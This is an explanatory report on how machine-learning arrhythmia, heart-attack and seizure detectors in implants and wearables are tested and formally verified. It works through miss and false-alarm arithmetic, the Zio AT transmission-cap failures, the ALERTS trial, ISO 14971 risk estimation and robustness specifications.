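# Verifying machine learning in medical implants and cardiac and seizure monitors: what must be proved and what cannot yet be

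## The devices and the machine learning inside them

Several kinds of medical implant and wearable monitor record the heart or brain continuously to catch events that can kill: a coronary occlusion (the blocked heart artery behind most heart attacks), a ventricular arrhythmia (a dangerously fast or chaotic rhythm of the heart's main chambers) or an epileptic seizure. In each device, software called the detector decides from the recorded signal whether an event is happening. Programmers wrote the older detectors by hand, as rules about heart rate or the shape of the signal. With machine learning, engineers collect recordings that experts have labelled, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels. The adjusted function contains a long list of numbers that no cardiologist can check by reading, so these detectors need their own verification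 methods.

Two kinds of error matter throughout this report. A miss is an event for which the person who should act receives an alarm too late or not at all. A false alarm is an alarm raised when no event is occurring.

### Kinds of device

An implantable cardiac monitor is a recorder about the size of a paperclip that sits under the skin of the chest. It follows the heart's rhythm for several years and sends suspicious episodes to a clinic, but gives no treatment. A pacemaker stimulates a heart that beats too slowly. An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) recognises lethal fast rhythms and treats them with pacing or a shock. A wearable defibrillator, for patients without an ICD, gives the shock through electrodes on the skin. AngelMed's Guardian implant warns its wearer of a heart attack.

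ECG patches stick to the chest and record for days or weeks. A handheld ECG takes a short recording when someone applies it, so it misses anything that happens between recordings. For epilepsy, implanted neurostimulators record from electrodes in or on the brain and deliver brief pulses of current in response to a suspected seizure. Wearable seizure detectors, often wristbands, identify convulsions largely from movement and alert a carer.

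An ECG records the heart's electrical signal through electrodes on the skin, and an electrogram records it through electrodes inside the body. An EEG records the brain's electrical signal.

### Which devices use machine learning, and where it runs

Most of the machine learning in implanted cardiac monitoring runs on servers rather than in the implant. Someone has to read every remote transmission from a cardiac implant, but between 73% and 90% call for no action, according to *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification*. To reduce this workload, manufacturers let the implant detect episodes as before and then sort them in the cloud. Medtronic's *AccuRhythm AI algorithms* describes such a filter for the company's LINQ monitors. It covers only atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers) and pauses in the heartbeat.

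The machine learning for Abbott's Assert-IQ monitor also runs on a server. According to the company's regulatory summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Assert-IQ (DM5000); Assert-IQ (DM5300); Assert-IQ (DM5500); Merlin.net (MN7000)* (2025), the detection algorithms in the implant did not change. Two neural networks on the server label each atrial fibrillation or pause episode true or false, and clinicians never see those labeled false.

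In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared cloud software from Implicity that reads episodes from Abbott, Biotronik, Boston Scientific and Medtronic monitors. Implicity (2026) describes it as a second filter for the alerts that remain after the manufacturers' own filtering. FDA (2026) states that the software is not for use in life-supporting systems or in "ECG monitors and alarm devices".

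A filter of this kind can delete an event that the implant recorded correctly, but it cannot recover one that the implant missed. Abbott's atrial fibrillation network kept 97.3% of the true episodes it received. If an implant detects 99% of events and a filter keeps 97% of those, about 96% of all events reach the clinic.

Less machine learning runs in the implants themselves, where every computation draws on a battery that has to last for years. The algorithm in *Premature ventricular contraction detection and estimation of daily burden* limits computation by running a simple test on every beat and a more demanding analysis of the beat's shape only on those that pass. For fast rhythms, Boston Scientific's *Dual-stage algorithms* describes a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions whose cut-offs come from data. The tree sorts episodes into ventricular rhythms, less dangerous ones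 and noise before the LUX-Dx II+ monitor sends them for review, which suggests that the tree runs in the implant. The AI in the BIOMONITOR IV applies only to atrial fibrillation, according to a footnote in the announcement from BIOTRONIK (2023).

The handheld Kardia 12L records an ECG through five electrodes on a single cable. Following a clearance that AliveCor (2026) announced in January, the device's software, KAI 12L, can recognise 39 heart conditions, including heart attacks. In the announcement, AliveCor does not say whether the software runs on a phone or a server.

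The Jewel is a wearable defibrillator from Element Science. FDA approved it on 30 April 2025 for adults at risk of sudden cardiac arrest who cannot have or do not want an implantable defibrillator (ICD). According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), a machine-learning model detects the arrhythmia, and the device then delivers a shock without a clinician's review. If the model misses an arrhythmia, the patient can die within minutes, and death from a failure to detect is the first possible harm the summary lists.

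In other devices, hand-written rules still do most of the first detection. *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* gives the default settings of three monitor algorithms: a pause is three seconds without a ventricular beat, a slow rhythm has more than two seconds between beats, and a fast rhythm has less than 0.34 seconds between beats, or more than about 176 beats a minute. Atrial fibrillation shows up as irregular spacing of beats over two minutes. Physicians set the Assert-IQ's values for pauses and for slow and fast rhythms themselves (FDA, 2025). The established ICDs also use rules on heart rate, with further rules that separate ventricular rhythms from those that start higher in the heart. *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection* notes that these further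 rules differ between manufacturers. In ICDs whose electrodes stay outside the heart and blood vessels, heart rate largely determines treatment, according to *A cluster of inappropriate shocks in a pediatric S-ICD patient*.

The Guardian's detector is also a hand-written rule, based on the ST segment, a stretch of each heartbeat's trace that shifts up or down when part of the heart muscle lacks blood. *AngelMed Guardian System* (Browning, Xu and Selzman, 2016) describes the rule for FDA's advisers. The implant records an electrogram every 90 seconds, or every 30 seconds after an abnormal one, and compares the ST level of each beat with a 24-hour baseline. An electrogram counts as shifted if it contains six shifted beats, and three shifted electrograms in a row set off the alarm.

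### From electrode to alarm

Nearly all of these devices go from signal to alarm in the same stages. Electrodes pick up a small voltage, and a circuit amplifies it and measures it at fixed intervals. At 250 measurements a second, a common rate for heart signals, four seconds of ECG become 1,000 numbers. The software cuts this stream into short stretches called windows. A neural network computes a score for each window, and the device classifies the window by comparing the score with a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the manufacturer has to choose where to set it.

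A single positive segment is seldom enough to trigger an alarm. The Jewel's model labels each segment of several seconds as shockable or not, and a set number of shockable segments in a row triggers the alarm. Chovanec, Petrů and colleagues (2024) report in *First human safety and effectiveness study of defibrillation* that this first stage takes 24 seconds. The device then charges its capacitors and sounds the alarm, so that a conscious patient can press a button to stop the shock. It keeps analysing the rhythm, waits eight more seconds and, if the patient has not pressed the button, delivers a 150-joule shock.

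Such joining rules delay the alarm, and anyone can calculate the delay for a hand-written rule. The Guardian records its first shifted electrogram at most 90 seconds after the shift begins, and the next two at 30-second intervals. If every electrogram in the run counts as shifted, the alarm sounds between 60 and 150 seconds after the shift begins.

The last step is delivery. The Jewel sounds its own alarm on the patient's body. The Assert-IQ sends an episode by Bluetooth to an app on the patient's phone, which forwards it to a server by mobile network or Wi-Fi. Neural networks on the server process the episode before it appears on a clinician's screen. A flat phone battery can keep a correctly detected episode from reaching the clinician, and no analysis of the neural networks would reveal that failure.

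### How a neural network computes its score

A neural network is a large number of simple sums arranged in layers. Each unit takes some numbers x₁, x₂, … as input, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The unit then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5 computes 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the inputs 0.6 and 0.2, so it outputs 0.5. For the inputs 0.1 and 0.2, the sum is −0.5 and the output is 0.

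The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at each position along the signal, so a given wave shape produces the same response wherever it falls in the window. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* reports that Medtronic's filter is a network of this type. The last layer combines its inputs into a single number s, which many detectors convert into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The score exceeds 0.5 exactly when s is positive, so with a threshold of 0.5, the decision about a window depends only on the sign of s.

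The ReLU step makes the network powerful but hard to analyse. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off units has its own weighted sum. A network with 1,000 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to examine one by one.

The makers of the Assert-IQ networks set the weights by training on thousands of electrograms that heart-rhythm specialists had graded. Abbott's *Changing the Game* (2026) adds that the company locked the models when it submitted them to the FDA. A locked network is a fixed function, so the same window always gives the same score. Verification depends on this because a result proved for one set of weights does not necessarily hold for a retrained version.

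### Measures of performance

Suppose that experts label 10,000 windows of four seconds each and find an event in 100 of them. A detector might produce these counts:

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Detector says "event" | 95 | 99 |
| Detector says "no event" | 5 | 9,801 |

Sensitivity is the share of true events the detector finds, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of event-free windows it does not flag, 9,801 of 9,900, or 99%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged windows that contain an event, 95 of 194, or 49%. Positive predictive value also depends on how common events are. If only 10 of the 10,000 windows contained an event, it would fall to about 9% at the same sensitivity and specificity.

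At a specificity of 99%, a device that sounded an alarm for every positive window would raise about 214 false alarms a day, since the 10,000 windows last about 11 hours. Joining rules are meant to reduce this number. Requiring three positive windows in a row would cut the false positive rate from one in a hundred to one in a million if errors were independent. The real reduction is smaller because errors are not independent. A loose electrode, for example, spoils many windows in succession.

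*False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* reported 3,019 false alarms in 78 of 134 patients with an older wearable defibrillator. It lists broken sleep and anxiety among the reasons people do not wear the device as prescribed, and a defibrillator cannot detect an arrhythmia when it is not worn.

Any percentage also depends on what the testers count. *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* reports that the Assert-IQ's sensitivity, in the same patients, was 93.0% by duration of atrial fibrillation and 99.4% by number of episodes. Sometimes testers cannot count the events a device misses. Browning and colleagues concluded that the Guardian's sensitivity could not be calculated accurately, because a patient who has no alarm and does not go to hospital leaves no record of whether an artery was blocked.

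### Verification, validation, testing and proof

Verification shows that a device meets its written specification, while validation shows that the device and its specification serve patients in real use. Abbott's summary for the Assert-IQ reports them separately. For verification, Abbott checked the software against its requirements. For validation, it tested the networks on episodes from patients whose data had not been used in training, then had expert users work through simulated clinical tasks.

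A device can meet its specification and still fail in a clinical trial, which tests whether the specification is good enough. The Guardian's rule suppresses the alarm at high heart rates, so its software meets the specification even if it stays silent during an occlusion when the patient's heart rate is high. FDA's reviewers listed the Guardian's laboratory and software testing as complete, but found that its trial, with 907 randomised patients, had not met its main goal for effectiveness.

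It also matters which part of a device a study tested. In the first human study of the Jewel, a single shock restored the rhythm in 16 of 18 patients. But an operator triggered each shock by hand and the investigators did not use the machine-learning detector, so the result is evidence that the shock works but does not show whether the detector does.

Engineers can verify a detector by testing or by proof. A test runs the detector on particular inputs and compares its outputs with the correct answers. It establishes nothing about untried inputs, and there are always many of these. If each of the 1,000 numbers in a window can take 4,096 values, the number of possible windows has more than 3,600 digits.

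Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, suppose the inputs to the unit with weights 2 and −1 are 0.6 and 0.2, and each can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction. The sum is smallest when the first input is 0.5 and the second is 0.3, which gives 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. It is largest at 0.7 and 0.1, which gives 0.8. The output therefore stays between 0.2 and 0.8 for every input in that range, and no test is needed to confirm it. Researchers apply the same reasoning to whole networks to prove robustness, which roughly means that small changes to a signal do not alter the decision. The proof covers only the stated set, and recordings are needed to check whether real patients' signals fall inside it.

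## What a missed event costs and how large a miss rate can be tolerated

A missed event can leave a dying patient without help, while a false alarm can ruin a night's sleep or cause a needless trip to hospital. How many misses can be tolerated depends on how often the event occurs, what happens to the patient if it goes untreated, and how fast.

### How quickly harm follows

Ventricular fibrillation leaves the least time for treatment. The heart's main chambers quiver and stop pumping, the patient faints within about ten seconds, and brain damage begins after roughly four to six minutes. Clinicians commonly estimate that the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for each minute without a shock or chest compressions. An alarm that brings help after 15 minutes therefore counts as a miss. Because the patient is unconscious and cannot call anyone, an ICD gives the shock itself.

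A coronary occlusion causes damage more slowly. Heart muscle begins to die about 20 to 30 minutes after the artery closes, first on the inner side of the wall, and the damage spreads outward over several hours. Doctors can limit it by reopening the artery with a catheter or a clot-dissolving drug, but only once the patient has reached them. Some occlusions cause no pain and others feel like indigestion. Gibson, Holmes and colleagues (2019), in *Implantable Cardiac Alert System for Early Recognition of ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, call symptoms a poor prompt for patients to seek care. An occlusion can also trigger ventricular fibrillation, which leaves only minutes to treat the patient.

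Most seizures end by themselves within two or three minutes. According to the International League Against Epilepsy, a convulsive seizure that lasts more than five minutes is unlikely to stop without drugs, and one that lasts more than 30 minutes may cause lasting brain damage.

Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) can follow a seizure of ordinary length. It kills about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, and a higher proportion of those with frequent convulsions. Most of these deaths happen at night with nobody watching. In the few that occurred in hospital monitoring units, breathing typically failed within minutes of the convulsion ending, and then the heart stopped. A carer who arrives within those minutes can turn the person over, rouse them or start resuscitation. Observational studies link night-time supervision to fewer deaths, but this is only indirect evidence that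 a seizure alarm would prevent them.

When an ICD misses an event, it withholds treatment. This can happen when the rhythm is slower than the lower limit a doctor has programmed. In ventricular fibrillation, the electrical signal can also become so small that the device fails to count some beats and computes too low a rate.

An ICD can also miss a dangerous rhythm because of the rules it uses to separate ventricular rhythms from those that start higher in the heart. A single-chamber ICD has an electrode only in the ventricle, so these rules must rely on ventricular beats alone. They typically use how suddenly the rhythm started, how regular it is and whether the beats have their normal shape. A ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the heart's main chambers) that starts gradually, or whose beats resemble normal ones, can be misclassified as a less dangerous rhythm. Many ICDs offer a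 timer that overrides these rules and starts treatment once a fast rhythm has lasted for a set period, but this leads to more unnecessary shocks.

### Relying on a silent monitor

A missed event can also leave a patient worse off than having no device, because a monitor changes what patients and carers do. Someone who might otherwise call an ambulance for chest pressure may wait if an implant that is supposed to sound an alarm during a heart attack stays silent, taking the silence as a sign that the pain is harmless. A carer who trusts a seizure alarm may stop checking on a child at night.

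The size of this effect depends on how many patients would have sought help without a monitor. Suppose that 60% of people with an occlusion would go to hospital because of their symptoms, but that people wearing a monitor go only when it sounds. A monitor with 95% sensitivity would then bring in many more people than no monitor, but one with 50% sensitivity would bring in fewer. Even with the better monitor, 3 in 100 patients (60% of the 5% it misses) would not go to hospital, although they would have gone without it. Real patients rely on their devices less completely, so the break-even sensitivity is below the 60% in this example.

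### The Zio AT: misses after correct detection

The Zio AT from iRhythm Technologies is an ECG patch that patients wear on the chest for up to 14 days. It sends suspected arrhythmias by Bluetooth to a gateway, which forwards them over the mobile network to the company's servers for analysis and reporting. Doctors could ask the company to notify them immediately of dangerous rhythms.

FDA inspectors visited the company's plant in Cypress, California, in July and August 2022. FDA (2022) describes a complaint about a patient who died while wearing the patch, after ventricular tachycardia and fibrillation. The doctor had asked to be notified of such events immediately but was notified eight days later. Another patient lost consciousness during 32 minutes of sustained ventricular tachycardia, which the system reported after a week.

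iRhythm's own investigation traced the problem to a cap on transmissions. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) gives the numbers: a device could send 100 recordings that the patient had triggered and 500 that it had detected automatically. Once it reached the limit, it stopped transmitting data for review. From June 2019 onwards, the company received 28 complaints about episodes that were serious enough for a notification but did not reach the doctor during the wear period because of the cap on automatic transmissions. They included complete heart block, ventricular tachycardia and a second death.

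The device gave the patient no sign that it had reached the limit. According to the patient manual, the patch and gateway "do not flash or make noise" when they work normally, so the patient could not tell a patch that had stopped transmitting from one that was working. Doctors saw a small alert on a report when a device neared or reached the limit, but FDA found that the labelling did not explain the alert or how to respond to it.

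iRhythm replied that the cap was a design limitation and not a nonconformance, the regulatory term for a failure to meet a requirement, and that it would not add visual cues. FDA disagreed. By design, devices were supposed to reach the limit only in rare cases, and the complaints showed that it happened more often than expected. The dispute matters for anyone verifying such a device. If the specification includes a cap of 500 transmissions, software that stops after the 500th passes verification, and the fault lies in the specification.

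Patients with frequent arrhythmias were also the most likely to lose their connection because of the cap, since they would use up their 500 transmissions sooner.

The inspectors found other ways in which a recorded event could fail to reach a doctor:

- The servers held back data from patients whose registration was incomplete, in some cases because billing or insurance details were missing. The inspectors reviewed 39 such cases, and iRhythm had known of the problem since at least 2017.
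- The company reused circuit boards from returned gateways without checking that it had erased the previous patient's data. The inspectors noted that old data could use up the new patient's transmissions. iRhythm later reported from its own tests that the heartbeat data would not have stayed on the board.
- Some gateways had no contact with the servers for 4 or 24 hours. The company's system generated tickets for these gaps, but staff did not handle them as complaints.

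The detector made no wrong decision in any of these failures. A test of the algorithm on recorded ECGs would have shown the same sensitivity before and after a device reached its cap.

The case is limited evidence of how much harm the misses caused. FDA called the Zio AT a contributing factor in the first death, but an inspector's observations are not the agency's final findings. Ventricular fibrillation kills within minutes, so a call to a clinic might have come too late even without the cap. An earlier notification could have helped if the patient had shorter episodes beforehand, but the published documents do not establish that this happened. FDA had cleared the patch only for patients who did not need real-time monitoring, while iRhythm advertised it for "high-risk patients" and "near real-time monitoring". In June 2023, the trade news site MedTech Dive counted 46 reports about the Zio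 AT in FDA's database, 31 of them published since the start of 2022. It noted that growing sales could explain the increase.

The company began a recall over the registration problem in September 2022 but kept the device on the market. In October 2024 it obtained two clearances for modified versions. Its chief executive said at the time that it was rebuilding its whole quality system, according to MedTech Dive. FDA's public summary of the second clearance lists laboratory and software tests but no clinical testing, and still excludes critical care patients. It does not mention the transmission limit, so it does not show whether the limit remains.

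A further inspection in July 2024 did concern the detector. iRhythm had minimum sensitivity levels for each type of rhythm, set when FDA cleared its software in 2019. FDA (2024) reports that the company had no written procedure for calculating those sensitivities and no record of having evaluated them for 2023. Without such a procedure and records, a company cannot show that its miss rate in use is still within the limits set at clearance.

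In December 2025 the US Justice Department demanded documents from iRhythm about the Zio AT and related reimbursement claims (*Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to iRhythm's annual accounts). The company also agreed to pay $45 million to investors who alleged that it had overstated the device's accuracy and timeliness, though it denied wrongdoing (Bloomberg Law, *iRhythm Reaches $45 Million Investor Deal in Heart Monitor Suit*, 2026). A court gave the settlement final approval in November 2026 (Ferrarin, *$45M Deal In IRhythm Heart Device Investor Suit Gets Final OK*, 2026). That month iRhythm postponed its application for a successor, the Zio MCT, to 2027 (Benzinga, *iRhythm Technologies Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

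### What an alarm achieves: the ALERTS trial

The Zio AT complaints concern alarms that failed to arrive. The ALERTS trial of the AngelMed Guardian tested how much patients gain from working alarms. All 907 patients were at high risk and received the implant. Investigators randomly assigned them to have the alarm on or off for six months, then switched it on for everyone. In the control group, whose alarms were off, the device still recorded shifts in the ST segment.

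The main measure of effectiveness combined three outcomes: death from a cardiac or unexplained cause, a new heart attack that caused a lasting change on the ECG, and arrival at a medical facility more than two hours after the device detected a problem. Gibson and colleagues reported one of these outcomes in 16 of 423 patients with alarms (3.8%) and 21 of 428 without (4.9%). The trial's statistical model gave a 0.786 probability that alarms had reduced the rate, below the target set in advance.

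ALERTS neither established a benefit nor ruled one out. Because just 37 patients were affected, the trial could have confirmed only a large benefit. If the true rates were 3.8% and 4.9%, a conventional trial would need about 5,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The main argument for the device is that it gets patients to care sooner. In an analysis that allowed 90 days for confirming an event, patients with alarms reached a medical facility 51 minutes after detection, compared with 30.6 hours for those without. After 51 minutes much of the threatened muscle can still be alive, and after 30 hours most of it is usually dead. But an alarm that prompts people to go to hospital will almost inevitably get them there sooner, and earlier arrival helps only those who have a treatable blockage. The measure also starts at detection, so it leaves out every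 occlusion the device missed.

Thirty patients had complications related to the implant system, but more than 90% of patients had none, which met the safety target. By comparison, the groups differed by only five patients on the main measure, although a complication is usually less serious than a heart attack.

The investigators also compared false positives, this time including data from after the randomised period. The rate was 0.164 per patient-year with alarms on, or about one every six years, and 0.678 with alarms off, or about one every 18 months. The second figure presumably counts hospital visits prompted by symptoms, since a device with its alarm off cannot raise a false alarm. Of all positives, 25.8% were correct with alarms on and 18.2% with alarms off.

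Patients made three-quarters fewer unnecessary visits with the alarm on, but the alarm may not account for all of that difference. Everyone had the alarm on after six months, so all the data without alarms come from the first half-year, when recently ill patients may be more anxious and have more symptoms. The published figures also suggest that the comparison was uneven. If the rates and percentages count the same visits, they imply about 0.06 correct positives per patient-year with alarms and 0.15 without, so patients with alarms went to hospital less often for real events as well as making fewer unnecessary visits.

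Even if the alarm did cause the reduction, it may have done so because patients stayed at home when the device was silent. Staying at home benefits patients whose symptoms are harmless but endangers those whose occlusion the device has missed.

FDA's reviewers stressed the missed target, while Gibson and colleagues concluded that the Guardian may help high-risk patients by identifying heart attacks without symptoms. FDA approved it in 2018. The disagreement is over whether faster arrival at the hospital is a good enough substitute for fewer deaths and less heart damage, which the trial was too small to measure.

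### From sensitivity to misses per year

A sensitivity figure becomes easier to judge when converted into patients. The expected number of misses per year is

misses = N × r × (1 − S)

where N is the number of patients, r the number of events per patient per year and S the sensitivity.

Suppose 10,000 patients wear a device and have 2 events per 100 patient-years, or 200 events a year. At a sensitivity of 95% the device misses 10 of them, and at 99% it misses 2.

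The formula assumes that every detected event leads to an alarm that someone receives in time. If only a fraction D of detected events does, the number of misses is N × r × (1 − S × D). The table shows the effect of losing 2% of alarms before they reach the person who should act.

| Sensitivity of the detector | Misses a year if every alarm arrives | Misses a year if 2% of alarms are lost |
|---|---|---|
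| 95% | 10 | 13.8 |
| 99% | 2 | 6.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Raising a detector's sensitivity from 99% to 99.9% removes nine in ten of the remaining misses if every alarm is delivered, but fewer than a third if 2% of alarms are lost. Once the detector is sensitive enough, a manufacturer prevents more deaths by fixing the phone connection than by retraining the detector.

The same calculation can be run backwards to find the sensitivity needed to keep deaths within a chosen limit. Suppose a manufacturer accepts at most one death from a missed event per 10,000 patient-years, with events occurring at the same rate of 2 per 100 patient-years. If 90% of missed events are fatal, as might be the case for ventricular fibrillation, the device can miss no more than 0.56% of events, which requires a sensitivity of 99.4%. If only 10% are fatal, a sensitivity of 95% is enough.

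These are averages over a population, and misses are not spread evenly across patients. A detector that finds 99% of events overall may miss every event in a patient whose electrogram has an unusual shape.

### From windows to false alarms

A device that monitors continuously has very few chances to miss an event and very many to raise a false alarm.

**Illustration 2: false alarms.** A detector that classifies four-second windows makes 21,600 decisions a day. At a specificity of 99.9% per window, it wrongly reports an event in one of every thousand event-free windows, or about 22 times a day. Limiting false detections to one a week requires a specificity of about 99.9993%, which allows at most one error in 151,200 windows, or about 6.6 per million.

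If a patient has 2 events per 100 years of monitoring, one false alarm a week amounts to about 2,600 false alarms for each event, and the patient would soon have good reason to ignore the device. To match the 0.164 false positives per patient-year in ALERTS, a detector with four-second windows could raise a false alarm in only about two windows in 100 million.

If the joining rule requires three positive windows in a row and errors are independent, an error rate of about 1.9% per window keeps false alarms to one a week. But the rule also makes the detector miss more true events. If an event lasts exactly three windows and the detector recognises each with a probability of 99%, the chance of recognising all three is 0.99³, or 97%, so the share of missed events rises from 1% to 3%. A longer event gives the detector more chances, so the rule mostly just delays detection. A delay of twelve seconds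 matters little in a coronary occlusion but more in ventricular fibrillation.

False detections can also cause misses directly. Suppose a patch had the Zio AT's cap of 500 automatic transmissions and sent every false detection from the detector in the second illustration. False detections alone would use about 300 transmissions in 14 days. If the specificity were 99.8% instead of 99.9%, they would reach the cap on the twelfth day, and the patch would then stop reporting.

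### Combining severity and probability under ISO 14971

Manufacturers record such estimates in a risk file. Most follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its guidance splits the probability into two factors:

P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, such as an event without an alarm, and P₂ is the probability that this situation leads to harm. In the first illustration, a sensitivity of 99% gives a P₁ of 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 misses per 10,000 patient-years. If 90% of missed events are fatal, P is 1.8 deaths per 10,000 patient-years. The manufacturer then looks up that probability and the severity "death" in a table that shows whether the risk is acceptable.

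ISO 14971 lets each manufacturer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, based on regulations, the state of the art and the concerns of patients and doctors. The manufacturer must then reduce unacceptable risks, first by changing the design, then by adding protective measures such as alarms, and only after that by relying on warnings and instructions. In the Zio AT case, iRhythm pointed to a notice to the doctor, the last and weakest of these options. Raising the cap would have been a design change, and adding a light or sound to the gateway would have been a protective measure.

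A small error in P can change the risk rating. When iRhythm assessed the danger from incomplete registrations, it miscalculated the probability of injury and rated the risk "Low". FDA repeated the calculation with the company's own procedure and got "Medium", which would have required iRhythm to update its risk documents. In another assessment, the company used a table whose probability levels did not match those in its procedure.

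P₁ is hard to estimate for software. A worn part fails at random, but a programming error causes a failure every time the same conditions occur, and nobody knows in advance how often they will. IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, therefore requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail when they are deciding how strictly to control its development. Applied literally to a neural network, that assumption would mean treating every event as missed. A manufacturer can instead use the miss rate measured on patient recordings for the network's wrong decisions, and assume that errors in the surrounding code will cause a failure. The measured rate holds only as long as those recordings resemble recordings from the patients who use the device.

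False alarms need their own entry in the risk file. They are highly probable but usually low in severity. An unnecessary shock is more serious because it is painful and can, in rare cases, start a dangerous rhythm. A device that gives therapy can therefore give up less specificity to gain sensitivity than one that only raises an alarm.

ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to check whether a measure against one risk increases another. A lower detection threshold, for example, may cause so many false alarms that patients take the device off. Suppose a wearable detector has a sensitivity of 95% and patients wear it 95% of the time, so it detects about 90% of all events. If a lower threshold raises the sensitivity to 99% but the extra false alarms reduce wear time to 80%, the device detects about 79% of events and misses more than twice as many as before.

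## Writing down the properties a detector must satisfy

No tool can directly check software against a limit on deaths from missed events, because that limit applies to a device and its patients together. Engineers therefore break the limit down into properties, which are statements about inputs and outputs precise enough that a program either satisfies or violates them. A formal verification tool then looks for a proof that a property always holds, or for a counterexample, a specific input for which it fails. Such a proof covers every execution that the specification allows, as *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026) notes, but anything the specification leaves out remains unchecked.

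In the formulas below, x is a window of n measurements x₁ to xₙ, f(x) is the network's score for it, and τ is the threshold. The detector outputs "event" when f(x) ≥ τ. The arrow ⇒ means "implies".

### Local robustness

The decision about a window should stay the same when the signal changes slightly:

for every x′: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for all i ⇒ decision(x′) = decision(x)

Each measurement may move up or down by at most δ, independently of the others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the size of a change this way, though its general definition allows other measures. The hazard is that a small amount of noise turns "event" into "no event". Current tools can prove robustness to such changes for small networks.

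The definition does not require the decision to be right. If a network mistakes a seizure for sleep, local robustness requires it to repeat the mistake for every nearby signal. A one-sided form avoids this by applying only to windows x that experts have labelled as events:

for every x′: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for all i ⇒ f(x′) ≥ τ

This form rules out missed events but not false alarms. A detector that reports an event for every window would satisfy it, so this form is useful only alongside a limit on false alarms.

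### What δ means in microvolts

*VNN* (2023) applies local robustness to detectors trained on two public collections of recordings, CHB-MIT for seizures and MIT-BIH for arrhythmias. Its values of δ go up to 0.01 for the EEGs and 0.2 for the ECGs. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, used values up to 0.002 and 0.4 on the same collections. These are bare numbers. Their size in microvolts (µV) depends on how the researchers scaled the recordings before training, and without the scaling nobody can convert them. For an ECG, δ = 0.2 could mean any of the following:

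| Scaling of the inputs | Assumption about the signal | δ = 0.2 in microvolts |
|---|---|---|
| Millivolts, unchanged | None | 200 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | Standard deviation of 250 µV | 50 |
| Lowest value set to 0, highest to 1 | Range of 2,000 µV | 400 |

Doctors commonly treat a rise of about 100 µV in the ST segment, in two neighbouring ECG leads, as a sign of a heart attack. Two of the three readings would therefore allow changes larger than this.

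A δ that is too large makes the property impossible to satisfy. For example, a window halfway between a normal window and a copy with the ST segment raised by 100 µV differs from each by at most 50 µV. If δ is 50 µV or more, local robustness requires the halfway window to have both the normal window's label and the raised copy's label. An arrhythmia detector may tolerate a larger δ, because it relies more on the timing and overall shape of the beats.

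A very small δ makes the property easy to prove but nearly worthless. The MIT-BIH recordings have a resolution of about 5 µV, so a smaller change could not appear in them. If researchers divide a scalp EEG by its standard deviation of 50 µV, a δ of 0.01 corresponds to 0.5 µV, which is less than the noise that electrodes and amplifiers ordinarily add.

Published noise levels are just as hard to compare. According to *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* (2020), a person can hardly recognise an ECG once deliberately chosen noise exceeds 0.01. At that level, the accuracy of a conventionally trained network fell from 80% to zero. The largest δ for ECGs in *VNN* is 20 times that noise level, but the two values can be compared only if both studies scaled their data in the same way.

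*TRACE* (2026), which tests an ECG classifier under noise, states its scale. Every lead has a standard deviation of one, so noise of 0.2 is a fifth of the lead's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 250 µV, the noise has a standard deviation of 50 µV, but individual values can be larger. Among 1,000 random values, the largest is typically a little over three standard deviations, here about 160 µV. A robustness proof at δ = 50 µV would therefore not cover this noise.

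Engineers can avoid the problem by stating the property in physical units. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on a network for drug delivery, does this in a specification language called Vehicle. The specification loads the averages and spreads used in training from a file and places the scaling step in front of the network, so every property refers to clinical values. A manufacturer could write "50 µV at the electrode" and leave the conversion to the tool. If the software scales each window by that window's own standard deviation, the same number of microvolts becomes a different δ in each window, and the proof has to include the division.

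### Robustness to changes that really occur

Real disturbances seldom move each measurement independently. The table gives simple formulas for five of them, where tᵢ is the time of measurement i.

| Disturbance | Changed measurement | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline drift, for example from breathing | xᵢ + a·sin(2πνtᵢ + φ) | Size a, frequency ν, starting point φ |
| Muscle noise | xᵢ + nᵢ, with nᵢ between −δ and δ | Every measurement separately |
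| Gain | g·xᵢ | Factor g |
| Time shift | xᵢ₊ₖ | Number of places k |
| Loose electrode | 0 throughout one lead | Which lead |

The detector must give an event window a score of at least τ for every value in a stated range. The hazard is that it misses an event because of something that happens when the device is worn normally, such as a patient rolling over on an electrode.

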